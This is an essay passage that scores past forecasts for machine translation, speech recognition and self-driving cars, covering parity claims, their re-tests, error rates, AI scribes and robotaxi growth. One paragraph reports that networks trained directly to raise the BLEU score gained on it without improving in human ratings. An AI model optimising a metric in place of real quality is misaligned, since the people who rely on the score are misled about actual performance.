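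The project ended because its dictionary cost too much to build. To translate the maintenance instruction "Remove fitting and drain plug", for example, the system needed an entry recording that tanks can be drained and plugs cannot. Without it, the system could treat "drain plug" as an order to drain a plug rather than as a part to remove. The evaluator estimated that one person could add about 450 terms a year, at $49 each. The Bureau dropped the project in September 1981 after spending over $2.7 million on machine translation in five years. The translations were often good, so a demonstration would have revealed little of this problem. A buyer needed to ask how much it would cost to extend the system to the next manual.

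By the 1990s Systran was available on US government computer networks. *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* (Pedtke, 1997) reports that more than 100,000 people had access to one of these networks, Intelink, but that users ran only several thousand translations a month.

The public got machine translation through the web. In April 2006 Google launched a free statistical translator. It had learned from large collections of human translations which phrases in one language tend to correspond to which phrases in another, so nobody had to write entries for individual words by hand. Ten years later Google reported more than 500 million users and over 100 billion words a day. That daily volume was a thousand times what the Foreign Broadcast Information Service had handled in a year.

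Dostert's forecast rates "not yet" at both of his deadlines, so the declaration was premature. Its final class is "late" because it came true afterwards. Routine use of edited Russian translations began by February 1964, ten years after the demonstration, and possibly sooner, since IBM had supplied an earlier machine in 1959. "Several languages" took until the 1970s or 1980s. Large-scale use by the general public came with the web, more than fifty years after the demonstration. None of these later uses relied on Garvin's codes, so the 1954 result was almost worthless as evidence about timing.

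### Google's neural system

In 2016, Google replaced its statistical translation system, which translated words and phrases and assembled a sentence from them, with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the new design. One network, the encoder, turns the whole source sentence into a list of vectors, each a row of numbers. A second network, the decoder, writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention calculates how much weight to give each part of the source.

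In symbols, the network assigns a translation *Y* of a sentence *X* the probability

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

where each *y* is a piece of the translation, and the program searches for a translation with a high score. Each choice depends on the entire source sentence and on everything the decoder has written so far, whereas the rules of 1954 saw only the neighbouring entry.

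Researchers had published the basic design in 2014, but it was not yet fit for a product because it was slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of the sentence. Wu and colleagues made it faster by using less precise arithmetic on special chips. They split rare words into common fragments, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". Omissions arose partly because the system scored a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, so each extra piece lowered the score and short translations had an advantage. The team corrected the score for length and added a penalty for leaving source words untranslated.

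The headline result was 60% fewer translation errors than the old system made, on isolated simple sentences. Evaluators rated translations on a scale from 0 to 6 rather than counting errors, and the 60% is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, and (4.26 − 3.69) ÷ (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.6. This was a big improvement, but readers probably took "60% fewer errors" to mean a count of errors.

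Wu and colleagues also found a good reason to distrust automatic scores. BLEU, the field's standard measure, counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. When the researchers trained some versions of the network directly to raise its BLEU score, the score went up but human raters saw no improvement.

When Google announced its neural translation system in late September 2016, the system was already handling all Chinese-to-English requests in Google Translate's web and mobile apps, about 18 million a day. In November the company extended it to translation between English and eight languages, which together made up more than a third of all requests.

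This declaration scores "on time", with a lag of zero to routine use and at most a few weeks to large-scale use. People also got the declared method, though researchers replaced its internal design with a better one, the Transformer, within about a year. The case is easier than Dostert's because Google already had hundreds of millions of users, who needed no new device, training or contract to get the better translations. The company also took little risk of being wrong, since it announced a system that it was already running. The paper's only forward-looking claim is the modest suggestion that quality is getting closer to that of average human translators.

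### Microsoft's parity claim and the re-tests

Eighteen months later, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system had reached parity with professional translators. The system was tested on the Chinese-to-English news set from the 2017 round of WMT, the field's annual contest. Another Microsoft team had claimed human parity in speech recognition in 2016.

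Hassan and colleagues tested their 2018 parity claim more carefully than many who make such claims. Bilingual raters saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and used a slider to score, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Some translations were deliberately damaged to catch careless raters. The colleague who ran the evaluation had not worked on the system, and the developers had not seen the human translations. The scores for the machine's translations did not differ significantly from those for professional translations, and were clearly higher than those for translations by non-professionals recruited online. Hassan and colleagues stated that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text, and that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors.

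Under the 2018 definition, a developer could reach parity by collecting less data. A system reaches parity if its scores do not differ significantly from the human ones, and a small test detects fewer differences than a large one. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each side gets *n* independent ratings. A difference is then significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds about 1.96 × √(2/n), which is 0.28 for 100 ratings a side and 0.06 for 2,000. The Swedish breast screening trial avoided this problem by setting its margin in advance.

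Microsoft released its translations, so other researchers could test the claim on the same output. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk re-tested it within months in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They asked professional translators to compare the machine and human versions, either sentence by sentence or as whole articles. On single sentences, the translators judged the machine version more accurate in 50% of cases and the human one in 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. On whole articles, they judged the human version more accurate in 52% of cases and the machine one in 37%, a statistically significant difference. The translators preferred the human text for fluency in both conditions.

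Raters need context because many translation errors don't show in a single sentence. If a translation gives a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, each sentence may look fine on its own. A rater who sees only one sentence also cannot tell whether "he" should have been "she".

Antonio Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, so turning it back into English is easier than translating text originally written in Chinese. When they counted only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations. Professional translators saw a wider gap between the two than other raters did.

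Members of both teams then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations. They recommend that evaluators use professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as accuracy, and use texts originally written in the source language.

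These re-tests reversed the parity finding, although the system had not changed and remained among the best of its time. Hassan and colleagues had reported their result accurately for single sentences. As a claim about news translation, it scores "delivered in narrower form" and counts as premature, because translating news means translating whole articles. Hassan and colleagues promised no product, so there is no deployment date to score. Hundreds of millions of people had already been using free machine translation for years, so the arrival of parity would have been a poor guide to when use would begin.

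Later claims held up slightly better. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied stricter conditions to three language directions in which systems had seemed to match or beat people at WMT in 2019. Only the claim of parity from English to German survived. That claim came a year after Microsoft's and concerned a different language pair, so it provides no firm evidence about Chinese.

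### Language models and translators' work

General-purpose language models have since overtaken systems built only for translation. At WMT 2024 they ranked at or near the top for most language pairs. The organisers titled that year's findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* and subtitled the 2025 findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Today's models are newer than those in either contest, so these results are best read as a minimum for what machines can do in late 2026.

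Early machine translation did translators little harm. ALPAC put the whole American workforce at under 5,000, full-time and part-time, and blamed its low pay on a surplus of translators. In Canada, METEO improved the job. Before it arrived, few translators stayed in the weather section for more than six months, because the bulletins were so tedious. Afterwards, Thouin reports, all but one had been there for at least two or three years, and the service had expanded across the country without more staff. Demand for translation grew much faster than machines could take over the work. The Translation Bureau's total workload almost quadrupled between 1968 and 1982, when it employed about 1,800 people.

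Free translation on phones, by contrast, seems to have slowed the growth of translator jobs. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. They estimate that without Google Translate, the United States would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs over the years 2010 to 2023. The figure refers to jobs that were never created, not layoffs, and depends on the assumption that areas with heavy use would otherwise have developed like the rest.

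Translators' pay may be falling before their employment does. Many are freelancers, and a freelancer who gets half as many commissions, or now corrects machine output at a lower rate per word, still counts as a working translator in a headcount. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower.

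## Speech recognition: dictation, deep learning and the parity claim of 2016

Speech recognition is easier to score than translation because researchers largely agree on what counts as a mistake. They compare a system's transcript with a careful human one and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose someone says "I did not pay the second bill" and the system prints "I did pay a second hand bill". It has dropped "not", replaced "the" with "a" and added "hand", so the error rate is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. All three mistakes count the same, although only the missing "not" reverses the meaning.

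An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the recordings were like. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* explains that speech varies with who is talking, where, how and about what. People reading a newspaper aloud speak clearly and in complete sentences. On the telephone they hesitate, interrupt and swallow words, and the line cuts off part of the sound. In a noisy room, echoes and other voices cover the words. Even similar recordings can give very different results. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that one version of IBM's system had error rates ranging from 7.2% to 12.7% across six collections of English telephone conversations.

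### Harpy and the targets of 1971

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year programme with unusually exact goals, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it. Reddy lists the targets in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. A system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers using a 1,000-word vocabulary. It had to keep misunderstood requests below 10% while using a set amount of computing power.

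Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system called Harpy in September 1976. It stored every sentence it could accept in one large network, in which each path was a possible pronunciation. As the sound came in, Harpy followed many paths at once and kept dropping all but the most promising, a technique called beam search. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, got 3% of spoken words wrong and misunderstood 5% of requests, half the permitted rate. It needed only about a tenth of the computing allowed.

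Harpy had severe limits. In the 1,011-word test, people could only ask for documents, and the grammar ruled out most things a person might say. Harpy also relied on sound templates made for each speaker. On strings of digits, a much easier task, its error rate was 2% with these templates and 7% with shared ones. Over the telephone it rose as high as 11%. A sentence cost about $5 to process.

Error rates depended heavily on the grammar. With the same 1,011-word vocabulary, Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, got 16% of sentences wrong under Harpy's simple grammar and 42% under a more complex one.

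Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. He was right, and the prediction scores "on time", but it was for a demonstration and set no date for a product. Eighteen years after Harpy, Wilpon (1994) wrote in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* that the technology could support only small vocabularies spoken in a rather stylised way. Software that let ordinary computer users dictate without pausing between words arrived in 1997, 21 years after the demonstration.

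Some methods from the DARPA work did end up in products, unlike the translation codes of 1954. *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, a 1997 survey by Rabiner, an AT&T researcher, still recommended beam search and hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probabilities for the sound it produces and the state that follows. James Baker had used such a model at Carnegie Mellon in 1974, in a system called Dragon, and later co-founded Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software. The DARPA work was therefore good evidence about which research to continue, but a forecaster who expected products soon afterwards would have been wrong by decades.

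### Five words and a billion calls

John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, was equally harsh about speech recognition. In 1969 he argued that it was futile because a machine would need a person's knowledge of language and everyday life. Wilpon of AT&T agreed 25 years later that no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But Pierce had overlooked how useful a machine could be even if it recognised only a few words.

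In 1985 AT&T began investigating whether callers could choose how to bill a call by speaking to a machine. The system had a vocabulary of five commands: "collect", "calling card", "person-to-person", a phrase for billing a third number, and "operator". In trials, about a fifth of responses also contained other sounds or words, such as background noise or "I want to make a … call please". Engineers therefore developed wordspotting, which picks the command out of the surrounding speech and noise. Callers who had trouble could say "operator" to reach a person.

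AT&T announced in March 1992 that it would introduce the system nationally and replace 3,000 to 6,000 operators, up to a third of the total, by the end of 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992) quoted a consultant who predicted confusion because the machine might mistake "I don't know" for "no" and hang up. The operators' union accused the company of announcing the system early to frighten workers before contract talks. Both objections were reasonable, since a test in one city is a weak basis for a national forecast and AT&T had a motive.

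In later field trials, the service still completed about 95% of the calls suitable for automation, and Wilpon expected it to handle over a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. This was a company researcher's estimate, and operating records would be better evidence, but Rabiner confirms that the service went into use. AT&T's announcement therefore counts as "on time" for routine use and, if the estimate is roughly right, for large-scale use within two years. Whether all the planned job cuts followed is best recorded separately as "unknown".

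Japan's national telephone company, NTT, launched a similar service earlier, in 1981. Its banking line recognised the ten digits and six control words. Wilpon reports that by the early 1990s it served over 600 banks and handled more than 360 million calls a year, but only about a quarter of customers chose to speak to it. If those customers called as often as the others, they made about 90 million spoken calls a year. Speech had an advantage in Japan because more than 80% of the country's telephones in 1981 had dials instead of push buttons.

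Some small vocabularies were hard to recognise. In *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, Yashchin and Ortel (1991) studied a New York telephone service that asked callers to say the number they had dialled. Nearly a third of the 1,636 recordings contained no speech. Among the clean recordings of digits, the system got 85% of single digits right but only 49% of whole numbers.

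Long numbers are hard to recognize because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. Most people also won't read out a card number three times, though they can easily repeat a word like "collect". Rabiner advised against building a service for credit card numbers until the error rate fell below 0.5% per digit. Even at that rate, the system would get about 8% of sixteen-digit numbers wrong if errors are independent (1 − 0.995¹⁶).

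### Dictation and Bill Gates's forecasts

In 1997 Dragon Systems and IBM started selling programs that took dictation at a normal speaking pace. Rabiner judged that the technology was by then good enough for dictating newspaper-style text if the program had a well-designed interface, but that error rates on radio broadcasts and telephone conversations were still too high for practical use.

That October, Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, predicted that over the next ten years speech recognition and speech output would work well enough to "become a standard part of the interface". Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008), which quotes him, describes this as a prediction that speech would overtake the keyboard, but in the quotation Gates expects people to use speech alongside the keyboard and mouse.

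Microsoft built speech recognition into Windows Vista, released in January 2007, but most people kept typing. Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about speech recognition again* quotes Gates as saying that millions of people did dictate, for example because they had repetitive strain injuries or worked with their hands, and that they had taken the time to train and adapt to the software. For most others, dictation was slower than typing once they had corrected the mistakes. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Moore's timeline of the field, cites a 2004 study in a rehabilitation journal that put a typical user's dictation speed at about 16 words a minute. Anyone who could type faster than 15 words a minute was less likely to benefit.

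Phones changed this because typing on them is awkward. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) dates the arrival of speech in the mainstream to the launch of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in late 2011. By that date, the 1997 forecast counts as "late" by about four years. The dictation programs were in routine use soon after their launch, but mainly among people with a strong reason to avoid typing.

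Gates kept naming new dates. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, reproduces a list of 18 targets another blogger collected from Gates's statements, ranging from 2001 to 2015 and not in order. In March 2004 Gates said speech would be in every device within ten years. InternetNews' *2014* quotes him as saying this meant people would dictate to their PCs and talk with their phones. By 2014 they could talk with their phones, but dictating to a PC was still unusual, so this prediction is classed as "delivered in narrower form".

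Gates made his clearest forecast in a talk at Carnegie Mellon on 21 February 2008. He said that in five years people would do more searches by speech than by keyboard, according to the transcript, Carnegie Mellon University's *College Tour* (2008). He had just joked that computer scientists had missed the date for speech recognition by only "a couple of decades or so". By February 2013 voice search existed, but people still typed far more searches than they spoke. This forecast also counts as "delivered in narrower form", and as premature.

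Each new date Gates gave is a separate declaration when judging his own record, but all of them together should count as one in a tally of the whole field. Otherwise, a single persistent optimist would add up to 18 failures to the tally, and speech would look much less predictable than it was.

Speech researchers were also too optimistic about dictation, though they had no product to sell. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares five surveys of people attending the field's main workshop, held between 1997 and 2021. In 1997 the median respondent expected more than half of new PCs to have dictation by 2000. In 2003 the median answer was 2010, and in 2009 it was 2015. Between the 1997 and 2003 surveys, forecasts for twelve developments moved later by an average of about six years, so respondents still expected to wait about as long.

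The 1997 group nevertheless found its own results surprisingly negative, and agreed to withhold them because of their possible effect on funding agencies, so they came out only in 2005. Outsiders in the late 1990s could read Gates's forecasts in the press but not the researchers' more cautious ones, such as a median date of 2020 for matching human transcribers. A forecaster who collects public declarations will miss unpublished opinions like these, which probably lean towards caution.

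### Neural networks in 2012

In November 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. They reported that deep neural networks beat the established method on various tests, sometimes by a large margin.

Speech systems at the time cut the sound into slices about a hundredth of a second apart. For each slice, a statistical model calculated how well the sound fitted each of several thousand small units of speech. A hidden Markov model then linked the units into words, and a language model favoured common word sequences. Hinton and colleagues replaced only the model that scored the slices. Their neural network processed several neighbouring slices together through many layers, which let it learn more complicated patterns in the sound.

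On recorded telephone conversations, with the same 309 hours of training speech, the error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The old method needed roughly 2,000 hours to do as well. The gains were smaller elsewhere. The error rate for Google's voice input fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, although the older system had trained on much more speech. For transcripts of YouTube videos, it fell only from 52.3% to 47.6%, which was still too high for them to be of much use as captions.

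Google used neural networks for speech recognition in the Jelly Bean version of its Android phone software, released in July 2012, four months before the paper appeared. The declaration therefore counts as "on time", with no lag to routine use and little, if any, to large-scale use. As with its neural translation four years later, Google could replace one part of a service that people already used. Siri had become popular with the older method, and Apple switched it to neural networks only in 2014.

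Few specialists had predicted this change of method. Moore and Marxer report that in 2009 the median respondent expected most systems to abandon hidden Markov models by 2033, and 29% answered "never". By 2015 the median had moved to 2025 and only 9% said "never". The same people had been too optimistic about products, so a general correction for hype would have made their already pessimistic forecasts about method worse.

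### The parity claim of 2016

Juang and Rabiner had already written in the early 1990s that systems with 96% word accuracy on a 1,000-word task sometimes rivalled human performance. Microsoft's claim in October 2016 was much bolder because it concerned real conversations.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested Microsoft's system on two sets of telephone calls from a public evaluation in 2000. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss an assigned topic. The CallHome calls are between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for such conversations, but Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a "personal communication" and decided to measure the rate themselves.

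A commercial firm already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, with one person typing and a second correcting. One week the researchers included the test calls without mentioning it, so the transcribers worked as they normally did.

IBM, a direct competitor, doubted the result and commissioned its own transcripts. Three people transcribed all the calls, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio, and a fourth checked their work. The table gives the error rates that Xiong et al. and Saon et al. reported.

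| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's claim holds up fairly well on Switchboard. Its system beat its own transcribers by a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 words in a test of 21,400. IBM's transcribers averaged a word error rate of 5.7% before checking and 5.3% afterwards, so the system was about as good as a professional's first attempt and slightly worse than a checked transcript. IBM preferred to quote its best transcriber, at 5.1%, but choosing the best of three after seeing the scores slightly overstates how accurate people usually are.

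The parity claim fails on CallHome, where every one of IBM's human transcripts, even the worst unchecked one, was clearly better than either company's system. Saon and colleagues attributed the difference between the two human scores to omissions, since their best transcriber left out far fewer words than Microsoft's had. Perhaps the commercial firm's usual customers didn't care about every "and" and "I". The human score depends on how carefully the transcribers work, and a company that wants to announce parity has little reason to pay for the most careful work.

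Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight other conversations. Neural networks are good at memorising voices, so part of the low error rate came from training on the same speakers. Few real products can be trained on recordings of nearly all their future users. The flaw was in the public test, and it helped IBM's system too.

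The parity claim scores "delivered in narrower form" and counts as premature. The system roughly matched professional transcribers doing ordinary work on telephone calls between strangers, but the paper's title referred to conversational speech in general. The field still did not regard the matter as settled in 2021, when the median respondent to Moore and Marxer's survey expected machines to match the average human transcriber in 2030, although only 21 people replied. Like Microsoft's translation claim in 2018, the speech claim came years after people had started using the technology.

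### What one average concealed

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared people saying identical short phrases, which differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain, so the main problem was probably how the systems handled pronunciation. The obvious remedy would be to add more recordings of Black speakers to the training data.

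A single error rate for all speakers would have hidden this gap. If nine tenths of a test's speech came from white speakers, these systems' overall error rate would be 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 35%, or 20.6%, close to the 19% for white speakers alone.

Today's systems make far fewer errors on average, but that does not show whether the gap has closed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of software that takes notes for doctors, still treats bias in speech recognition as one of its six themes. This is evidence of continuing concern, not a new measurement. The size of the gap in 2026 is therefore best recorded as "unknown" until someone repeats the 2020 comparison with current systems.

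Newer systems also sometimes invent text, a mistake that barely affects the word error rate. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Readers can miss these errors more easily than garbled words because an invented sentence can be perfectly fluent, which matters a great deal if the transcript is a medical record.

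### Speech in 2026

Medicine is one of the busiest new markets. An AI scribe listens to a doctor and patient, transcribes the conversation, and uses a language model to draft the medical note for the doctor to correct. *Beyond human ears* cites one large American health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million patient visits in 14 months. This is routine use, though it averages only about 360 visits per physician, or 25 a month, little more than one per working day. Many physicians probably joined partway through, and others may have tried the scribe and rarely used it again. Whether scribes now write a tenth of all medical notes is unknown.

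AI scribes saved less time in studies closer to ordinary practice. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found 69% less time spent on notes in simulated consultations. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covered 10,336 real emergency visits and found a saving of 73 seconds per visit, or 28%, after adjusting for differences between patients. The emergency study did not assign scribes at random, so doctors may have used them where they expected the most help.

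The saving is much smaller when scribe users are compared with non-users. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which users cut their time per visit from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, while non-users went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period. Only the difference, 12 seconds of the users' 30-second reduction, can reasonably be credited to the scribe.

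Doctors may value scribes for other reasons. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports a randomised trial in which two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla, both improved doctors' well-being, and DAX also made their work feel less demanding. It also cites a multi-site study in which scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and had about one extra visit every two weeks. These gains are useful but modest for a tool that can draft every note.

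Speech recognition was common in call centres well before today's language models. Gates said in 2008 that Microsoft's Tellme software handled the vast majority of American directory enquiries, though he was describing his own company's product. In Moore and Marxer's 2021 survey, the median respondent thought that most automated telephone systems already accepted more than spoken digits. That question did not cover how many callers get what they want without a human.

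Voice assistants clearly meet the threshold for large-scale use. Apple said in 2024 that people made 1.5 billion Siri requests a day, and Amazon said in early 2025 that 600 million devices had its assistant, Alexa. Requests are the better measure, since device counts include speakers that nobody uses. Even good recognition has not made people want to talk to machines everywhere. Moore's timeline includes a 2016 survey in which only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public.

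Voice agents go further and hold a whole conversation to complete a task. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. When the firm let applicants choose, 78% picked the agent. This is strong evidence that voice agents can work in one structured kind of conversation, where most of the questions are known in advance and a person makes the final decision.

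## Self-driving cars: from the 2007 race to the robotaxis of 2026

Engineers had to make self-driving cars far more reliable than dictation software before anyone could use them without supervision. A voice agent can ask a job applicant to repeat an answer it misheard, but a car that misjudges a junction may kill someone. Executives still forecast driverless cars with great confidence, often naming a year, which makes their forecasts fairly easy to score.

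### Demonstrations and races

In the summer of 1979, Brooks helped the roboticist Hans Moravec test a cart at Stanford that took nine pictures, spent fifteen minutes planning a path, and drove one metre of it blind. Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, puts its average speed at four metres an hour. By 1987, Dickmanns's van could follow an empty stretch of autobahn near Munich at up to 96 kilometres an hour.

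In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,800 miles while they worked the accelerator and brake. Most of the route was highway, the easiest kind of road, but they still had to steer for about 50 miles. In Karpathy's terms, the van's steering had not quite reached its second nine (99%).

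DARPA, the agency behind the 1971 speech targets, organised three races for driverless cars. In the first, in March 2004, the best car covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert route. In October 2005, five cars finished a similar course, and Stanford's came first.

The third race, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, took place on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. Each car had to drive about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying the state's traffic laws. It had to merge, overtake, park and wait its turn at four-way stops. DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the roads in advance, but told them which places to visit only five minutes before the start. It also sent out several dozen cars with human drivers to create traffic. Of the 35 teams in the qualifying rounds, 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize at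 an average speed of about 14 miles an hour, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech.

This was a blind test, since DARPA designed the course and judged the driving, but the task was much easier than driving in a city. The cars met no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and never had to go faster than about 30 miles an hour. The six finishers drove about 360 miles in total, and two of them, from MIT and Cornell, collided. Patel's human standard was one mistake every 400,000 miles, so even 360 flawless miles would have been far too few to show whether the cars could match it.

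The race was a better guide to who would develop later self-driving cars and what equipment they would use. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Five of the six finishers had used a spinning laser sensor from Velodyne, the company Ford later invested in. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, thirteen years after the race. Its engineers had by then replaced much of the software with neural networks, so the cars used the same kinds of sensors and maps as in 2007 but largely newer methods of recognising what was on the road.

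### What executives promised

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made one of the first famous forecasts on 25 September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at the company's headquarters. Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In December 2015 Elon Musk predicted "complete autonomy" for Tesla's cars in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

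John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. General Motors, which had bought the self-driving company Cruise in 2016, told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless fleets in dense cities in 2019.

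Zimmer had much less control over what he promised than the carmakers did. He ran an app and depended on other companies for the cars, and his forecast about ownership also required millions of people to give up cars they owned. Ford's promise of a level 4 car allowed for limits on where and in what weather it could drive, while Musk named no operating limits.

Ford committed $1 billion to the self-driving company Argo AI in 2017 but closed it in 2022, without having produced the high-volume self-driving vehicle it had announced for 2021. BMW and Volvo also missed their 2021 targets.

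Brooks has kept a list of 20 such forecasts since March 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, either on time or late. Brooks fixed the list before anyone knew the outcomes, which is an important advantage over most collections of failed predictions. But he does not explain how he chose the 20, and he applies a strict definition of driverless. Under a looser definition, some of the forecasts would probably count as having come true late.

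The 18 failed forecasts are good evidence that people in the car industry were too optimistic in those years, but much weaker evidence about AI forecasts in general. If the 18 forecasts were independent, a true success rate above about 15% would be hard to reconcile with no successes (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). But the executives read the same news and faced the same technical obstacle. If their forecasts amounted to only three separate judgements, even a success rate of 63% would produce three failures one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

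### Brooks's counter-forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists the main predictions about taxis and their status in late 2026.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly correct |
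| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of one major US city | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years, unless remote helpers disqualify the service |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, and by 2031 | No city seems close |

Brooks was much closer than the executives. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens too soon, so a forecaster who makes many of them about difficult technology will have a good record even if the technology never arrives. The prediction about a ban on human drivers also had a latest date, 2031. Brooks now thinks it is in grave danger of failing and admits that he was too optimistic.

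Brooks has also changed his definition between predictions. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels" like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, but that it was not what everyone had expected, because people help the cars remotely. In mid-2026 his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* relaxed the rule for the prediction about 50 cities to count cars with remote helpers. This could not change the result, because Waymo had no chance of reaching 50 cities by 2028. If he applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

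### How the robotaxis arrived

By Brin's deadline in September 2017, Waymo was driving selected families around the suburbs of Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel. The driverless rides of October 2020 began in the same suburbs, which had wide roads and dry weather. Waymo took several more years to reach the general public in San Francisco.

Cruise was at first ahead in San Francisco, where it began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car, and the car dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about the accident. General Motors suspended the service later that year and closed it in December 2024. The case shows forecasters that routine use can end. Someone who scored General Motors's declaration in the summer of 2023 would have recorded a late success, but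 eighteen months later the service had closed.

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, a fivefold increase in eleven months. They then took another eleven months to double, reaching 500,000 in the company's March 2026 announcement. After that, Waymo stopped publishing new figures. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, gave no weekly number in its quarterly calls in July and October, and a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" in November. FutureSearch estimates that the true figure was between 550,000 and 700,000 by then, because both the fleet and the miles driven had grown.

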